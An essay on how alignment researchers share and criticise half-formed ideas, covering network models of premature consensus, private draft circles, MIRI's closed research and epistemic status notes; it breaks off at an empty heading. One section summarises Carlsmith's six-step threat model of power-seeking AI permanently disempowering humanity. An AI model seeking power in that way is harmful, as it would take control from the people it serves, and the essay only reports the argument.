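Each researcher in the pooled group has a 35% chance of wrongly giving up on the method, compared with 40% for one working alone. But the pooled group is more than five times as likely to lose the method altogether, because its members make their mistakes together. Whether that matters depends on how many researchers the work needs. One who persists may be enough if the others will listen later, but not if the work needs all three.

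Working apart also doesn't help if they meet straight after the first try, because they have the same three results as the pooled group. For it to help, anyone whose try succeeded has to collect more results before the meeting.

### When the effect disappears

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings. In groups of ten where each member used their method 1,000 times a round, the gap between cycles and complete networks was less than 2% when the new method succeeded 51% of the time. They found no gap when it succeeded 52.5% of the time or more.

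Group size also mattered. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, complete networks settled on the better method in 99.12% of runs, taking an average of 20 rounds. Cycles did so in 100% of runs but took an average of 1,977 rounds. Few people would accept that delay to avoid an error that occurs in less than 1% of runs. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard, because the group is small, each batch of data is small, or the methods are almost equally good.

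The three-researcher case behaves similarly. Each row below changes one thing about the original. Researchers keep the method if their estimate is exactly 0.5.

| Case | All give up, results pooled | All give up, working apart |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| New method works 80% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Each researcher tries it ten times | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 30 researchers instead of three | 0.10 | Almost 0 |

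In their preprint, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". The published abstract leaves this out, and the published paper says only that the results should reduce confidence in the effect to some degree. Zollman's view also seems to have shifted. In 2007 he wrote that the three networks ranked the same however far apart the two methods were, but his review of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), cites Rosenstock and colleagues for the point that the value of diversity "depends critically on the difficulty of the problem".

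The same review describes several laboratory experiments in which people in small networks searched for the best of many options. The groups sometimes did better when members heard less from one another, because they tried a wider range of options. In one experiment, which Rosenstock and colleagues also cite, sparser networks seemed to do better on harder searches. The effect therefore isn't limited to simulations, although searching for a high score in a laboratory isn't much like doing conceptual research.

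Alignment research may well be hard enough for the effect to matter. The field was small and divided when the Alignment Forum opened, so perhaps only a dozen people knew any one approach well. Posting early also makes the batches of results smaller. An author who would have reported ten results together reports them one at a time, and readers could lose interest after any bad one.

When two methods succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time, choosing the worse one makes almost no difference. Premature agreement matters mainly when one approach is much better but the evidence is too noisy to show it. That could easily be true of approaches to controlling systems that nobody has built yet, since experiments on today's models may provide only weak evidence about which will work.

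Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think other remedies are better than keeping people uninformed. Some researchers could go on exploring an approach that looks unpromising, or the group could agree on how much evidence it needs before dropping one. In the three-researcher case, if each agreed to try the method ten times, the risk of losing it would fall from 0.35 to 0.10 without anyone hiding a result. But people left to themselves will probably explore too little, because exploring benefits everyone while the burden falls on the explorer. A grantmaker could pay somebody to continue exploring.

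Readers might also protect themselves by giving less weight to what others report. In the simulations in *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), agents who discount their neighbours' evidence converge to the truth more slowly. This delay helps only if the first few results are misleading, which readers can't know in advance.

### Whether to publish half of a result

In all these simulations, researchers report their results as soon as they have them. Real researchers may prefer to keep a partial result to themselves until they have finished the rest, so that nobody else uses it to finish first.

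Scientists usually give credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first, which is a reason to publish quickly. *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (Heesen and Bright, 2021) cites work by Thomas Boyer, Michael Strevens and Heesen suggesting that the same incentive applies to intermediate results. A simple example of a race, not taken from these papers, shows how this could happen.

Suppose Lind and a rival are working on a problem with two stages, and each is always equally likely to be the next to complete a stage. The first to publish a stage earns one point of credit. Lind has just solved the first stage. If she publishes it, she gets one point and has an even chance of earning another for the second, so her expected total is 1.5 points.

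If Lind keeps her first-stage solution secret, half the time she will solve the second stage before her rival solves the first, and collect both points. The other half of the time, her rival will solve and publish the first stage, and they will have equal chances of solving the second. Secrecy therefore earns her an average of ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25 points, compared with 1 + ½ = 1.5 for publishing, so she should publish. This also benefits everyone else, because the problem is solved sooner. If a stage takes one person a year on average, two people working on the second stage will finish it in about six months, compared with about nine months if Lind keeps her solution secret.

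The result depends on how much credit the first stage earns. If it were worth a quarter of a point, she could expect 0.75 points from publishing and 0.875 from secrecy. The two are equal when the first stage is worth half a point. An alignment researcher can get karma for an unfinished idea, but if employers and grantmakers mostly look at finished papers, the idea may earn less than half as much credit as the final result. In that case, to encourage early sharing, a forum has to make partial work count for more.

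The race model also assumes that the first stage is correct. If Lind publishes a mistake, her rival builds on it instead of solving that stage independently, as the rival would have had to do if Lind had kept her result secret. Publishing intermediate results therefore speeds the group up partly by removing a check, much as a complete network does in Zollman's model.

### The case against review before publication

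Heesen and Bright want to abolish prepublication peer review. Under their proposal, scientists would put their work online when they think it's ready and post new versions in response to comments. Journals would select from work that is already public, and any review would happen at that stage. Parts of mathematics and physics already work much like this. The Alignment Forum works in a fairly similar way, with comments after publication and a yearly review in place of a journal's selection.

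They consider twelve aspects of scientific life to judge whether the change would help science produce knowledge efficiently. They expect an improvement in six, including how soon scientists share results and how they spend their time. They expect little or no change in four, including the detection of fraud and science's susceptibility to fads. They think the evidence is too thin to judge the other two: whether review gives outsiders a useful guarantee, and whether unknown scientists would still find readers.

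They conclude that, on present evidence, abolishing review is never worse and sometimes better. This argument avoids weighing the aspects against each other, but it treats the two unknown aspects as neutral, and either could turn out badly. The worry about unknown scientists is especially relevant to forums, where nobody has to read a newcomer's post.

The argument also gives only limited support to posting unfinished ideas. Heesen and Bright want to remove the months a paper spends waiting for reviewers, without reducing the time its author spends on the work. They acknowledge that going faster can increase the risk of error. Their proposal still lets authors wait until they think the work is ready, so an author can accept it and keep a half-formed idea private.

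### Arguments, votes and reputations

The researchers in Zollman's model exchange data, while many alignment posts mostly contain arguments. Only more trials can reveal that a set of results was unlucky, whereas readers can find the flaw in a bad argument by reading it. Sharing an argument widely spreads its mistakes, but each extra reader also makes it more likely that someone will report them, as the earlier formula for detection shows.

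A researcher can also judge an argument for an approach without working on that approach. In Zollman's model, a method that everyone has dropped produces no more evidence, so the group can never return to it. But an alignment researcher might read about someone else's experiment and realise that it supports an idea they gave up on years ago.

Arguments bring a different problem because they can be repeated without adding evidence. In the model, ten colleagues who report results each have a separate sample, but ten posts that rely on one analogy contain only one piece of evidence, however independent they seem. Zollman's review describes one experiment in which people failed to discount repeated information properly, and two in which the group's estimates leaned towards the first guesses of its best-connected members.

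A few researchers have modelled the exchange of arguments directly. The review describes simulations by Borg and colleagues in which one claim can count against another. Whether communication helped depended on how agents shared information and whether they would pass on arguments against their own current position. An author who posts only the arguments for an idea may therefore help the group much less than one who also posts their doubts.

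Forum readers also see one another's verdicts, often without the reasons. Suppose a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. You draw two blue and one red, after three people have said red. The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, which is enough to cancel out your draw, and the second person's answer adds a little more evidence for red. You should therefore say red, so nobody after you learns about your blue marbles. This is an *information cascade*, and it can lead a group of perfectly rational people to the wrong answer even when all their marbles together point to the right one, a mistake they could avoid by showing one another their marbles.

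On the EA Forum, Emrik argued that cascades like this give established authors extra votes because of their reputation. Emrik suggested letting authors post anonymously for a week before revealing their names, but wasn't sure this would do more good than harm, since an author's name also helps readers find good posts. A rough post that explains its reasoning is closer to showing the marbles than a confident conclusion with a high karma score, which is more like an announcement.

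The simulated researchers also report every result honestly and switch methods as soon as their credence crosses 0.5, even if that means admitting they were wrong. The reputational models described earlier predict that authors who care about their reputation may do neither.

Some stubbornness could help the group. When Zollman gave his agents very strong initial opinions, complete networks became the most reliable, because nobody abandoned a method after a few bad results. Sparse networks became worse, and many still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. A group can therefore benefit from stubborn members or from limited communication, but having both can keep it from agreeing.

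This is only a partial defence of lock-in. Zollman's stubborn agents give every result its full weight and need many results to change their minds, whereas somebody like Ortiz finds a new defence whatever the results are. The agents also help their group only because they keep trying the method and reporting what happens, so an author who defends an old post while working on something else produces nothing for others to learn from.

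Rosenstock and colleagues mention another model, by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, in which some agents aren't trying to learn and only want to persuade the others. In that model, more connected groups did better. If some people posting on a forum mainly want to protect a position they have already taken, this is a reason for everyone else to share their results widely.

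## Drafts and private review circles

Lind could have sent her proposal to four people she trusts before posting it, and one of them might have found the flaw while she had no public position to defend. This is a *private review circle*, a small group that an author picks to comment on a draft before publication. A lot of criticism in alignment research already happens in these circles, so people who read only the forums never see it.

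### Why drafts get more comments than posts

Wei Dai told LessWrong readers in a question post that people sometimes invited him to comment on AI safety drafts in Google Docs. The drafts quickly filled with discussion, some of it from people who almost never took part on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. A draft often had about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, which would be 40 or 50 comments based on the Forum's 2021 average. This was Dai's impression of the drafts he saw, not a count, and some of the comments only pointed out typos.

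The people who answered him gave several explanations. Someone who works for an organisation may not want their offhand thoughts on the record. A Google Docs comment attaches to a particular line, so everyone can see what it refers to. Being invited to comment also makes people feel that the author wants their opinion in particular. That probably matters a lot, because a reader who sees a flaw in a public post can assume somebody else will point it out.

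Lukas Gloor wrote that polishing a comment takes him three to five times as long as writing a rough one, which often removes his motivation to comment. Among people who know him, he can write that AIs might take a complicated series of actions without anyone thinking he is confident about it. In public, he would feel a strong urge to qualify the statement. If other people are like him, someone with time for six rough comments on a draft could manage only one or two on a public post. This could explain much of the tenfold difference even if nobody were afraid.

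Raymond Arnold, of the LessWrong team, put more weight on trust. In public, people may attack a loosely worded remark and miss its point, and the writer then has to argue about a side issue or appear to ignore a critic. Oliver Habryka added that a conversation usually becomes collaborative only to the extent that every pair of participants trust each other. The number of pairs grows much faster than the group, from 10 among five people to 780 among forty. If each pair independently has a 98% chance (an invented figure) of trusting each other enough to think aloud, every pair does so in about 82% of groups of five, 40% of groups of ten, and practically no groups of forty.

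Arnold also thought the software made revision easier. In a shared document, authors revise as comments come in, so a second draft develops without anyone planning it. A blog author has to set aside time for a second draft, and Arnold said that posting publicly feels "final", which makes revising seem odd. If he is right, publishing can discourage even authors with no reputation to protect from revising.

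### The case for refining ideas in private

A LessWrong user called Thrasymachus defended sharing drafts privately. He usually knows who can improve his work, so opening it to everyone would lower the average quality of the criticism. When he sends somebody a draft, he also implicitly promises to take their comments seriously, which he doesn't owe to everyone who replies to a post. And he would rather make an embarrassing mistake in front of a few people than leave it on the internet for years.

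He thought the arrangement was good for readers too. Small networks refine early work, and an author who publishes the result stakes their reputation on it being worth reading. If the circle was an echo chamber and missed a serious objection, people could then debate the objection in public, with better-developed positions on both sides.

He is probably right about quality, since four experts can find more problems than forty readers who mostly keep quiet. But the best comment matters more than the average one, and a public post can attract the only useful comment along with many poor ones. An author who uses a private circle has also revised the idea several times, and defended it to people whose opinion they value, before the public argument starts. As Falk and Zimmermann's bowl of peas experiment suggests, a private circle probably does more to protect authors from embarrassment than to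 keep them from becoming attached to their ideas.

Paul Christiano defended private conversation on different grounds. He guessed that a tailored explanation is about twice as efficient as a post, which would make up for the explainer's time. If reading a post takes an hour, a conversation would take half an hour from each of two people, the same total. But explaining an idea to 40 people this way would take Lind 20 hours, and Christiano accepted that publishing makes more sense when the author's time is worth more than the readers'.

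Dai replied that correcting errors works much better in a group, because everyone following a public discussion sees a mistake as soon as one person points it out. If Lind's tenth private conversation revealed a flaw in her idea, she would have to go back and tell the first nine people. Dai thought very few people would do this, partly because it would embarrass them.

### Lost arguments and missing people

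Authors leave many comments out of the final text because they disagree with them or have no room, so nobody outside the circle learns of the objections. Thrasymachus pointed out that a commenter can adapt a private comment and post it publicly. Arnold answered that people don't do this in practice, and that reminding them wouldn't change their incentives. Losing these objections does the most harm when the author is already committed to a position. Lind could privately dismiss a sound objection without anyone else noticing, whereas in a public thread another reader could take it up.

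Thrasymachus was more worried about people who could contribute to a good circle but never get into one. He hoped that members would notice outsiders who commented well in public and invite them next time. But as more discussion moves into drafts, newcomers have fewer public threads where they can show their ability, and they may not know which questions people are discussing.

Even when he was invited, Dai found commenting on drafts less fun than commenting in public, because he feared that a dumb comment would cost him his next invitation. Without one, he might miss the argument altogether, since many drafts came out much later or never. He had got access to a couple of important drafts only because he found out about them by accident and asked. He also felt he had to impress people he had never talked to, who didn't post on public forums. Rohin Shah had felt something similar, though not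 strongly or often. Arnold said this changed his view of how safe private drafts feel to commenters, and noticed that he was comfortable mainly in documents where he already knew everyone.

This anxiety could make the criticism worse. Say a commenter thinks of an objection that has a 20% chance of being right and would defeat the proposal if it were. Lind would want to hear it, but the commenter would probably look foolish for raising it and may choose a safer comment, such as correcting a typo. Someone suggested that Google Docs should let commenters hide their names from one another, or show their comments only to the author. Either setting would ease the fear of being judged by other commenters, but it wouldn't do much about the fear of not being asked back if the author can still see who wrote what.

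Showing someone a draft as a favour can also become an obligation. In the discussion under *A challenge for AGI organizations*, one person asked why the writers hadn't run the post past the people it was about. Another objected to making this a norm. He had concluded from many interviews with people who post on LessWrong and the EA Forum that the norm had already kept important things from being published, because it made publishing anything about an organisation two or three times as hard.

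### Choosing reviewers with different blind spots

A circle may overlook a flaw because all its members take the same thing for granted. Let half the serious flaws in proposals like Lind's be visible only to people who train language models, and the other half only to people who study how human checkers behave. A reviewer with the right background finds a flaw half the time. (All of this is invented.) If Lind asks four model trainers, the chance that somebody finds the flaw is

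0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁴) ≈ 0.47,

and if she asks two people from each field it is

1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

Adding a fifth trainer to the first group would raise 0.47 by less than two percentage points, while adding one person who studies human checkers would raise it by 25. Even someone who studies human checkers but is half as good at finding flaws would add 12.5 points. The most useful person to ask next is therefore often someone from a different field rather than the best reviewer Lind knows.

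Unless they make a point of choosing differently, most authors ask people they know whose earlier comments they found useful. A reviewer who thinks the whole approach is mistaken may have little to say about improving individual paragraphs, so the author stops asking them. Each choice is reasonable, but after several drafts the remaining reviewers all agree about the basics. An author who always writes for the same few friends may also drift towards their views, as people did in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment when they knew what their listener thought.

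Lind could ask for comments from at least one person who has publicly rejected her kind of approach. She could also show the draft to different groups in turn, as Arnold suggested, and save the last version for somebody who hasn't read the earlier ones. To avoid an information cascade, she could ask everyone for a short private verdict before opening the document to discussion. These suggestions are plausible but rest on reasoning and analogy, not on trials with alignment drafts.

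Authors can also get comments from a language model before any person sees a draft. Lind can show a model a silly mistake without harming her reputation, and she doesn't have to be on anyone's list to use one. Its comments may be most useful for unclear passages and missing examples, leaving the human reviewers more time for the central idea. But models were probably trained on the forum posts that shaped Lind's thinking, and if she counted favourable comments from two companies' models as two separate opinions, she would be repeating the mistake in her proposal. Accepting a model's rewording could also bring her post under LessWrong's labelling rule.

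### Drafts in public

Several people have looked for something between a closed document and an ordinary post. A LessWrong writer uses the term *butterfly ideas* for new thoughts that are too fragile to debate yet. Someone who calls an idea a butterfly is asking friends to explore it for a while before testing it. They are also reassuring those friends that exploring the idea doesn't mean agreeing with it, and that agreeing wouldn't commit them to act.

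In the writer's main example, a friend suggested a plan that would have required a lot from the writer, who immediately argued against it. The friend protested, so they talked instead about the friend's goals and how each of them read the evidence. A week later, all the writer's objections had turned out to be correct, and they dropped the plan. The writer was glad to have learned what the friend wanted, but early criticism would have led to the same decision sooner. The example therefore gives more support for delaying criticism to get to know someone than for delaying it to reach the right answer.

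Asking for a delay also conflicts with Said Achmiz's case for early criticism, though a week's delay does little harm if the author builds nothing on the idea in the meantime. The writer almost never shares butterfly ideas online or in large group chats, because people there read with partial attention and respond to a simplified version of what they read. Some readers wanted to set up an online group for such ideas. The writer thought this was worth trying but doubted it would be as good as a conversation with a close friend.

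The EA Forum's team proposed a Draft Amnesty Day, when people could post unfinished work publicly. People often told the team that posting was intimidating, and many had drafts that sat in Google Drive until they finished them months later or gave up. Under the proposal, visitors who weren't logged in wouldn't see the drafts by default, other users could hide them, and search engines might not list them. The team suggested a note for the top of each draft, saying that the author hadn't thought the ideas through and asking commenters to be nice but also to say what was wrong. Authors could post a finished version later. The Forum has since held events on this model.

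The rules mainly protect an author's reputation, since few people will hold someone to a draft that carries such a note and is hard to find a year later. They do less for authors who have already made up their minds. One reader said that his drafts usually needed polish, and that he wasn't uncertain about their conclusions. An amnesty would let him post sooner, but it wouldn't make his views more tentative.

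One reader thought the Forum needed fewer and better posts. Another replied that hastily written bullet points can contain important ideas, and that one set of off-the-cuff thoughts was still among the best things to read on its subject. A third pointed out that if dozens of drafts appeared on one day, they wouldn't all get feedback, which had been a problem with the MIRI summer programme's day of posting in 2018. Someone also suggested a message in the comment box discouraging negative feedback, but this would defeat much of the purpose of posting a draft.

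The team planned to hold the event once and see how it went, but the proposal included no measure of success. The number of drafts posted would show only that people took part. To find out whether the event helped authors correct their ideas, the team would have to count how many drafts received a substantial objection and how many of their authors then changed or dropped their claims.

On LessWrong, a commenter proposed a permanent label, such as "rough draft" or "high-context", for posts not written to be understandable to everyone, so that readers who didn't want to work through them could skip them. The site had no such label at the time, and another commenter feared that without one people would downvote rough posts. An effective label may also keep some useful critics from reading the draft, as with Gao's rough posts.

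The first commenter also suggested treating posts more like wiki pages. Authors would rewrite them in response to comments, entirely if necessary, and readers could attach notes to particular passages or propose edits. Authors would feel less pressure to get the first version right, and nothing would feel final. Readers would need to see the earlier versions, though. Otherwise old comments would refer to missing passages, and anyone who had built on a mistaken claim might never learn that the author had removed it.

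Another proposal was to let an author publish a whole sequence as a first draft, collect comments, and perhaps hand the next draft to somebody else. The model was a university course, where the first lecturer may have invented the ideas but later ones improve the explanation. This addresses an author's attachment to a position more directly than a label does, because the second writer has no earlier statements to stay consistent with. But it requires finding a capable person who wants to rewrite someone else's work.

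LessWrong's developers considered giving authors control over the comments on their own posts. They acknowledged that this could discourage criticism, but argued that critics could still write posts in reply, and that many of these conversations would otherwise happen in private. Writing a post takes much more effort than commenting, so some objections would still be lost.

### MIRI's closed research

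In November 2018 MIRI went much further than private review. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", staying inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit for safety. AI researchers were then used to posting preprints, and Axios (2018), in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to concerns about openness.

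MIRI kept its research private partly because an insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and it was very hard to predict which insights would. MIRI also thought that privacy improved the research itself. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote that researchers flinched away from ideas whose possible dangers they hadn't yet thought through. They reported that they could think more freely in closed rooms and at retreats. He had also noticed that people don't realize how much attention they give to how their work will look to others until they know that nobody outside will see it. The policy let researchers have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

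These reports don't isolate the effect of secrecy. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) observed that small research retreats in general seem to spark unusually productive conversations, presumably in large part because they are novel and short. A closed retreat may work well for those reasons alone.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and raise money, and to reduce the useful feedback it got from visitors and researchers elsewhere. He thought these disadvantages would be substantial but that the policy would still speed up the research significantly. He wrote that no one on the team expected the new lines of research to fail soon.

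Two years later he wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it their main focus. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly for the time they thought remained. MIRI still kept most of its other research closed by default, although it had published some, including the work on infra-Bayesianism.

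Working in private didn't stop MIRI from giving up a favoured project about three years after making it a priority. It's impossible to tell from this case whether outsiders would have found the problem sooner, since public research programmes fail too. The colleagues who did see the work probably shared many of its assumptions. In 2018 MIRI said it could relax its old requirements but still wanted recruits who were "fairly close on research taste".

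Confidentiality continued in at least one later project. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept and Kwa, 2023) covers the year Kwa spent at MIRI from September 2022. In the comments, Kwa explained that his team avoided sharing ideas that came from Soares because they feared Soares's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up its progress. Kwa had come to believe that the team didn't have enough evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

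He estimated the danger with some very rough figures. He gave Soares's way of thinking a 15% chance of being useful. If it was useful, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading with a careful team, and a 50% chance if the team's members talked to many people without publishing. The chance of harm was therefore between about 2% (0.15 × 0.15) and 8% (0.15 × 0.5). When he was more confident in the methods, he would have given them a 45% chance of being useful, which raises the range to about 7% to 22%.

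In this calculation, the better the team thinks its ideas are, the stronger the case for hiding them. But hiding them cuts off outside criticism that might show they aren't so good, so a closed group can go on overrating its work, which helps justify staying closed. Kwa had wanted the project to become less private over time, because the team had developed concrete research directions and could get feedback on those without sharing everything behind them. Soares replied that he only thought he *might* have ideas that could speed up AI. He added that his agreement had let the team's leader judge what to share, though he had perhaps not made this clear to everyone.

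Secrecy also affected outsiders. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* includes the complaint that in some research areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or what had failed. Others could spend years repeating that work. Not hearing about a failure can help, as in Zollman's model, but only when the failure was misleading.

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI wrote up many of its background views for the public, and by January 2024 it expected policy and communications to take priority over research. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) said it had scaled back its alignment research ambitions in 2021 and 2022. It changed course more because it was losing hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time than because it had reached a conclusion about secrecy.

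### Joe Carlsmith's published reviews

Soares also took part in a much more open kind of review. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, April 2021) breaks an argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps: (1) it will become feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive; (4) some of the dangerous ones will seek power in very harmful ways; (5) this will permanently disempower humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps were true, and multiplied them to get about 5%.

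His employer, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, asked a range of people to review the draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021), posted in December 2021, contains the reviews whose authors agreed to publication, some of his replies, and a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. Two more reviews followed in 2022 and 2023, along with forecasts by 21 people with strong forecasting records.

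The circle was unusually varied. The reviewers included Soares and other people who worked on AI risk, several academic philosophers, and an anonymous academic computer scientist. One of the philosophers, David Thorstad, later criticised the power-seeking theorems. Not every reviewer was new to the report, since Carlsmith thanks one of them, Ben Garfinkel, in it for earlier discussions. An economist kept their review private, but most of the other arguments are public, so anyone can read an objection that Carlsmith rejected and decide whether he was right to reject it.

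In his review, published separately as *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned but called its 5% estimate much too low. He and another reviewer, Eli Lifland, objected to how the report divided up the risk. Lifland thought that asking step by step how a catastrophe could happen biased people towards low estimates. He preferred to ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Carlsmith had foreseen part of this problem and included an appendix on the pitfalls of long chains of steps.

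A product of six probabilities is sensitive to small changes in each one. If all six were equal, each would have to be about 0.61 to give 5%, and raising each to 0.68 would roughly double the result. A reviewer could therefore disagree only slightly with each step and still disagree strongly with the conclusion.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to more than 10%. This brought him closer to Soares and Lifland, but he didn't explain the change in the note. The reviews may have persuaded him, or he may have been reacting to developments in AI since April 2021. We can say only that publishing a figure under his own name and defending it against invited critics didn't stop him from doubling it about a year later.

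The doubling also doesn't show that Carlsmith had been careless. In a later essay, he pointed out that you should never think your credence in something is more than 50% likely to double. Your current credence should equal the average of the credences you might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. If he was at 5% and thought he had a 60% chance of reaching 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 0.6 × 10% = 6% to the average, so his credence should already have been above 5%. A 50% chance of doubling is consistent only if his credence would otherwise fall to zero. A sensible person at 5% could therefore easily end up at 10%, though someone whose estimate kept rising should wonder why they hadn't raised it sooner.

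The report was essentially complete when the reviews came out, and Carlsmith recorded his new estimate in a note beside the old one without recalculating the six steps. Criticism that late is less likely to change how an author frames the question, which was Soares and Lifland's main aim. Reviews of a two-page outline might have affected the structure more, but the outline would have given reviewers much less detail to assess.

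Few authors have an employer who can recruit a dozen specialists, but Lind could still ask her four reviewers to let her publish their strongest unresolved objections under her post, with her answers. Newcomers then wouldn't have to rediscover the same problems. If she later defended the proposal with quite different answers, readers could compare them with her original ones.

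## Stating uncertainty and whether it keeps an author free to revise

Even without reviewers, Lind can say how unsure she is. An author who writes that a proposal will probably work seems to have less to take back than one who writes that it works. How much less depends on the wording, because some expressions of doubt commit an author to far more than others.

### One claim with four kinds of hedge

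Lind claims that people will catch most of two models' mistakes by checking only the answers where the models disagree. She could add a general disclaimer, an *epistemic status* note saying how she came to believe the claim, or a *credence* (a degree of belief stated as a probability). Or she could say what would change her mind.

| Device | What Lind writes | What it commits her to |
|---|---|---|
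| General disclaimer | "These are rough thoughts and I may well be wrong." | Nothing that a result could contradict |
| Epistemic status note | "I had this idea last week and have tested nothing. I'm mainly relying on the models coming from different companies." | Her account of why she believes it |
| Credence | "I'm 70% sure this would catch at least four in five mistakes." | A figure that readers can score after a test |
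| What would change her mind | "If the models share more than a fifth of their mistakes, I'll drop this." | A particular response to a particular result |

Suppose a test finds that the models share 60% of their mistakes. If Lind wrote only the disclaimer, she can say she warned everyone and keep believing in the method, since she never said how well it should do. The status note helps her critics even before the test. They can point out that both companies trained their models on much of the same text, which removes her main reason. If she then gives a different main reason, readers can see that she switched.

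A 70% credence is harder to refute than it looks, because about three in ten claims that deserve it should still turn out false. But if Lind makes 20 unrelated claims at that level, about 14 should be true. If only eight are, she was almost certainly overconfident, since an author whose 70% claims come true 70% of the time would do that badly about once in 200 tries.

Saying what would change her mind is the strictest of the four, but it covers only the result she thought of. If a commenter objects that tired checkers will approve wrong answers, readers can't tell from what she wrote how she ought to respond.

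In practice the categories overlap. One LessWrong commenter insisted that an epistemic status gives the reasons for confidence, not the amount, so "it's written in a textbook" would count as one, but most authors do mention the amount. The EA Forum explainer *Epistemic status* suggests that authors also list their possible biases, qualifications, effort, who gave feedback, and which reasons actually persuaded them. The last item is probably the most useful to a critic, because posts often contain arguments that their authors added after they were already persuaded.

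### From fixed tags to free text

Raymond Arnold, writing as Raemon (2018), proposed in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* that LessWrong add a field where authors could mark a post as exploratory, their best guess or authoritative. In the comments, a user called quanticle explained where the notes came from. A blogger called muflax had tagged posts as strongly believed, partially believed or not believed. Gwern, another blogger, replaced the tags with standard words that intelligence analysts use for probabilities. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, turned them into free text, and other people then used the space to be witty. Quanticle had come to ignore most of the notes. (One of the examples in the EA Forum explainer is "Divine revelation".)

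Quanticle wanted a fixed list so that readers could compare and filter posts. Another commenter disliked having to choose among options that were all slightly wrong. Both have a point, but a fixed list mainly helps readers decide what to read. It wouldn't help a critic much, because a critic needs to know why Lind trusts the two models to make different mistakes.

Arnold was thinking of a post by Sarah Constantin that sounded much more confident than she was, and some readers had complained. She said she found it harder to think while checking whether her words sounded modest enough. Arnold thought a separate field would let people like her write down models "concrete enough to be wrong" without seeming to believe they had found the one true answer. A commenter, by contrast, found that looking for words that matched his confidence helped him work out what he meant.

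The note is also supposed to make it easier for an author to back down. In *Epistemic Status*, a post announcing that he was adding such notes to his site, Krycho blames the need to seem confident for arguments in which "no one dares lose face". If he is right, a note should help an author who fears for her reputation. A dated note might also help an author who has talked herself into a claim. Lind, for example, could reread hers a month later and see that she had been unsure when she posted the claim.

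### Ngo and Dai on half-formed ideas

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, told Wei Dai that sharing half-formed ideas had helped make Ngo productive. Their exchange is in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai's page of quick takes, and apparently dates from the spring of 2025. Ngo also wrote the sequence *Replacing Fear*, which opens with *From fear to excitement* (2023) and recommends being motivated by excitement instead of fear when working.

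Dai had argued that the world badly needs more careful philosophical reasoning. Ngo replied that he attributed his own productivity largely to being less careful than other people. He thought much of the value of blogs came from writers who were less careful than academics have to be. But he didn't recommend this to everyone, and said many people on LessWrong should be more careful.

Dai was surprised that Ngo expected him to object. He believed careful thinking can and should be a social activity, so people have to share half-formed ideas along the way. His conditions were that authors should not be or seem too confident, and that they should follow later discussions and argue against over-enthusiastic readers.

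Being too confident and appearing too confident are separate faults. Constantin's post only appeared too confident, and a sentence at the top could have fixed that. Following later discussions is much more work, and the work grows with each new post. An author who posts 30 ideas a year and spends two hours a year following the discussion of each one would need 300 hours a year by the end of the fifth year. Few people would keep this up, and Dai's own 2009 post on decision theory still carries no warning about its bug.

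Dai also told Ngo that he was reluctant to spread his ideas to more people, because he didn't want to be responsible for anyone overconfidently putting them into practice. Ngo called his side of the argument a "self-narrative", and neither offered evidence beyond their own experience.

### Whether the warning lasts as long as the claim

A commenter on the EA Forum argued that disclaimers fail to prevent the harm that wrong claims do, because readers don't remember the disclaimers. People often remember a claim after forgetting where it came from, which psychologists call *source amnesia*. The commenter's impression was that how widely people cited a Scott Alexander post had little to do with how much he hedged it. The danger seemed greatest in areas such as politics, where people tend to be overconfident anyway.

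The post's author looked up one study of source amnesia. Its healthy participants often forgot which of two experimenters had told them a fact, but rarely forgot that it was one of the two. Readers might similarly remember that a post contained ideas to play with, even if they forgot the exact wording of the note. The author added that if people do forget their sources, they must take Facebook posts as seriously as journal papers. In that case, a forum post would do some good just by being better than what its readers usually see.

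When asked for evidence, the first commenter was fairly sure they had seen people cite hedged posts as authoritative, but couldn't remember which posts. Someone who had studied misinformation at university then brought up an experiment in which researchers gave people false information and later retracted it. The information still affected people's reasoning even when they remembered the retraction well. Warning them in advance about this specific effect reduced it more than a general reminder that people don't always check facts before passing them on. Adding a plausible alternative explanation to the specific warning reduced the effect further, but didn't remove it.

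This counts against the general disclaimer in particular, since "I may well be wrong" resembles the weaker warning. It also suggests that if Lind has to withdraw her proposal, she should explain how the shared mistakes affect the method and what people could do instead. If she only retracts it, people may keep relying on the old idea because they have nothing to replace it with.

The EA Forum explainer accepts part of the objection. It warns that a note can give authors false confidence that they have dealt with the problem, and recommends repeating serious doubts in the body of the post.

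### What stated doubt does to trust

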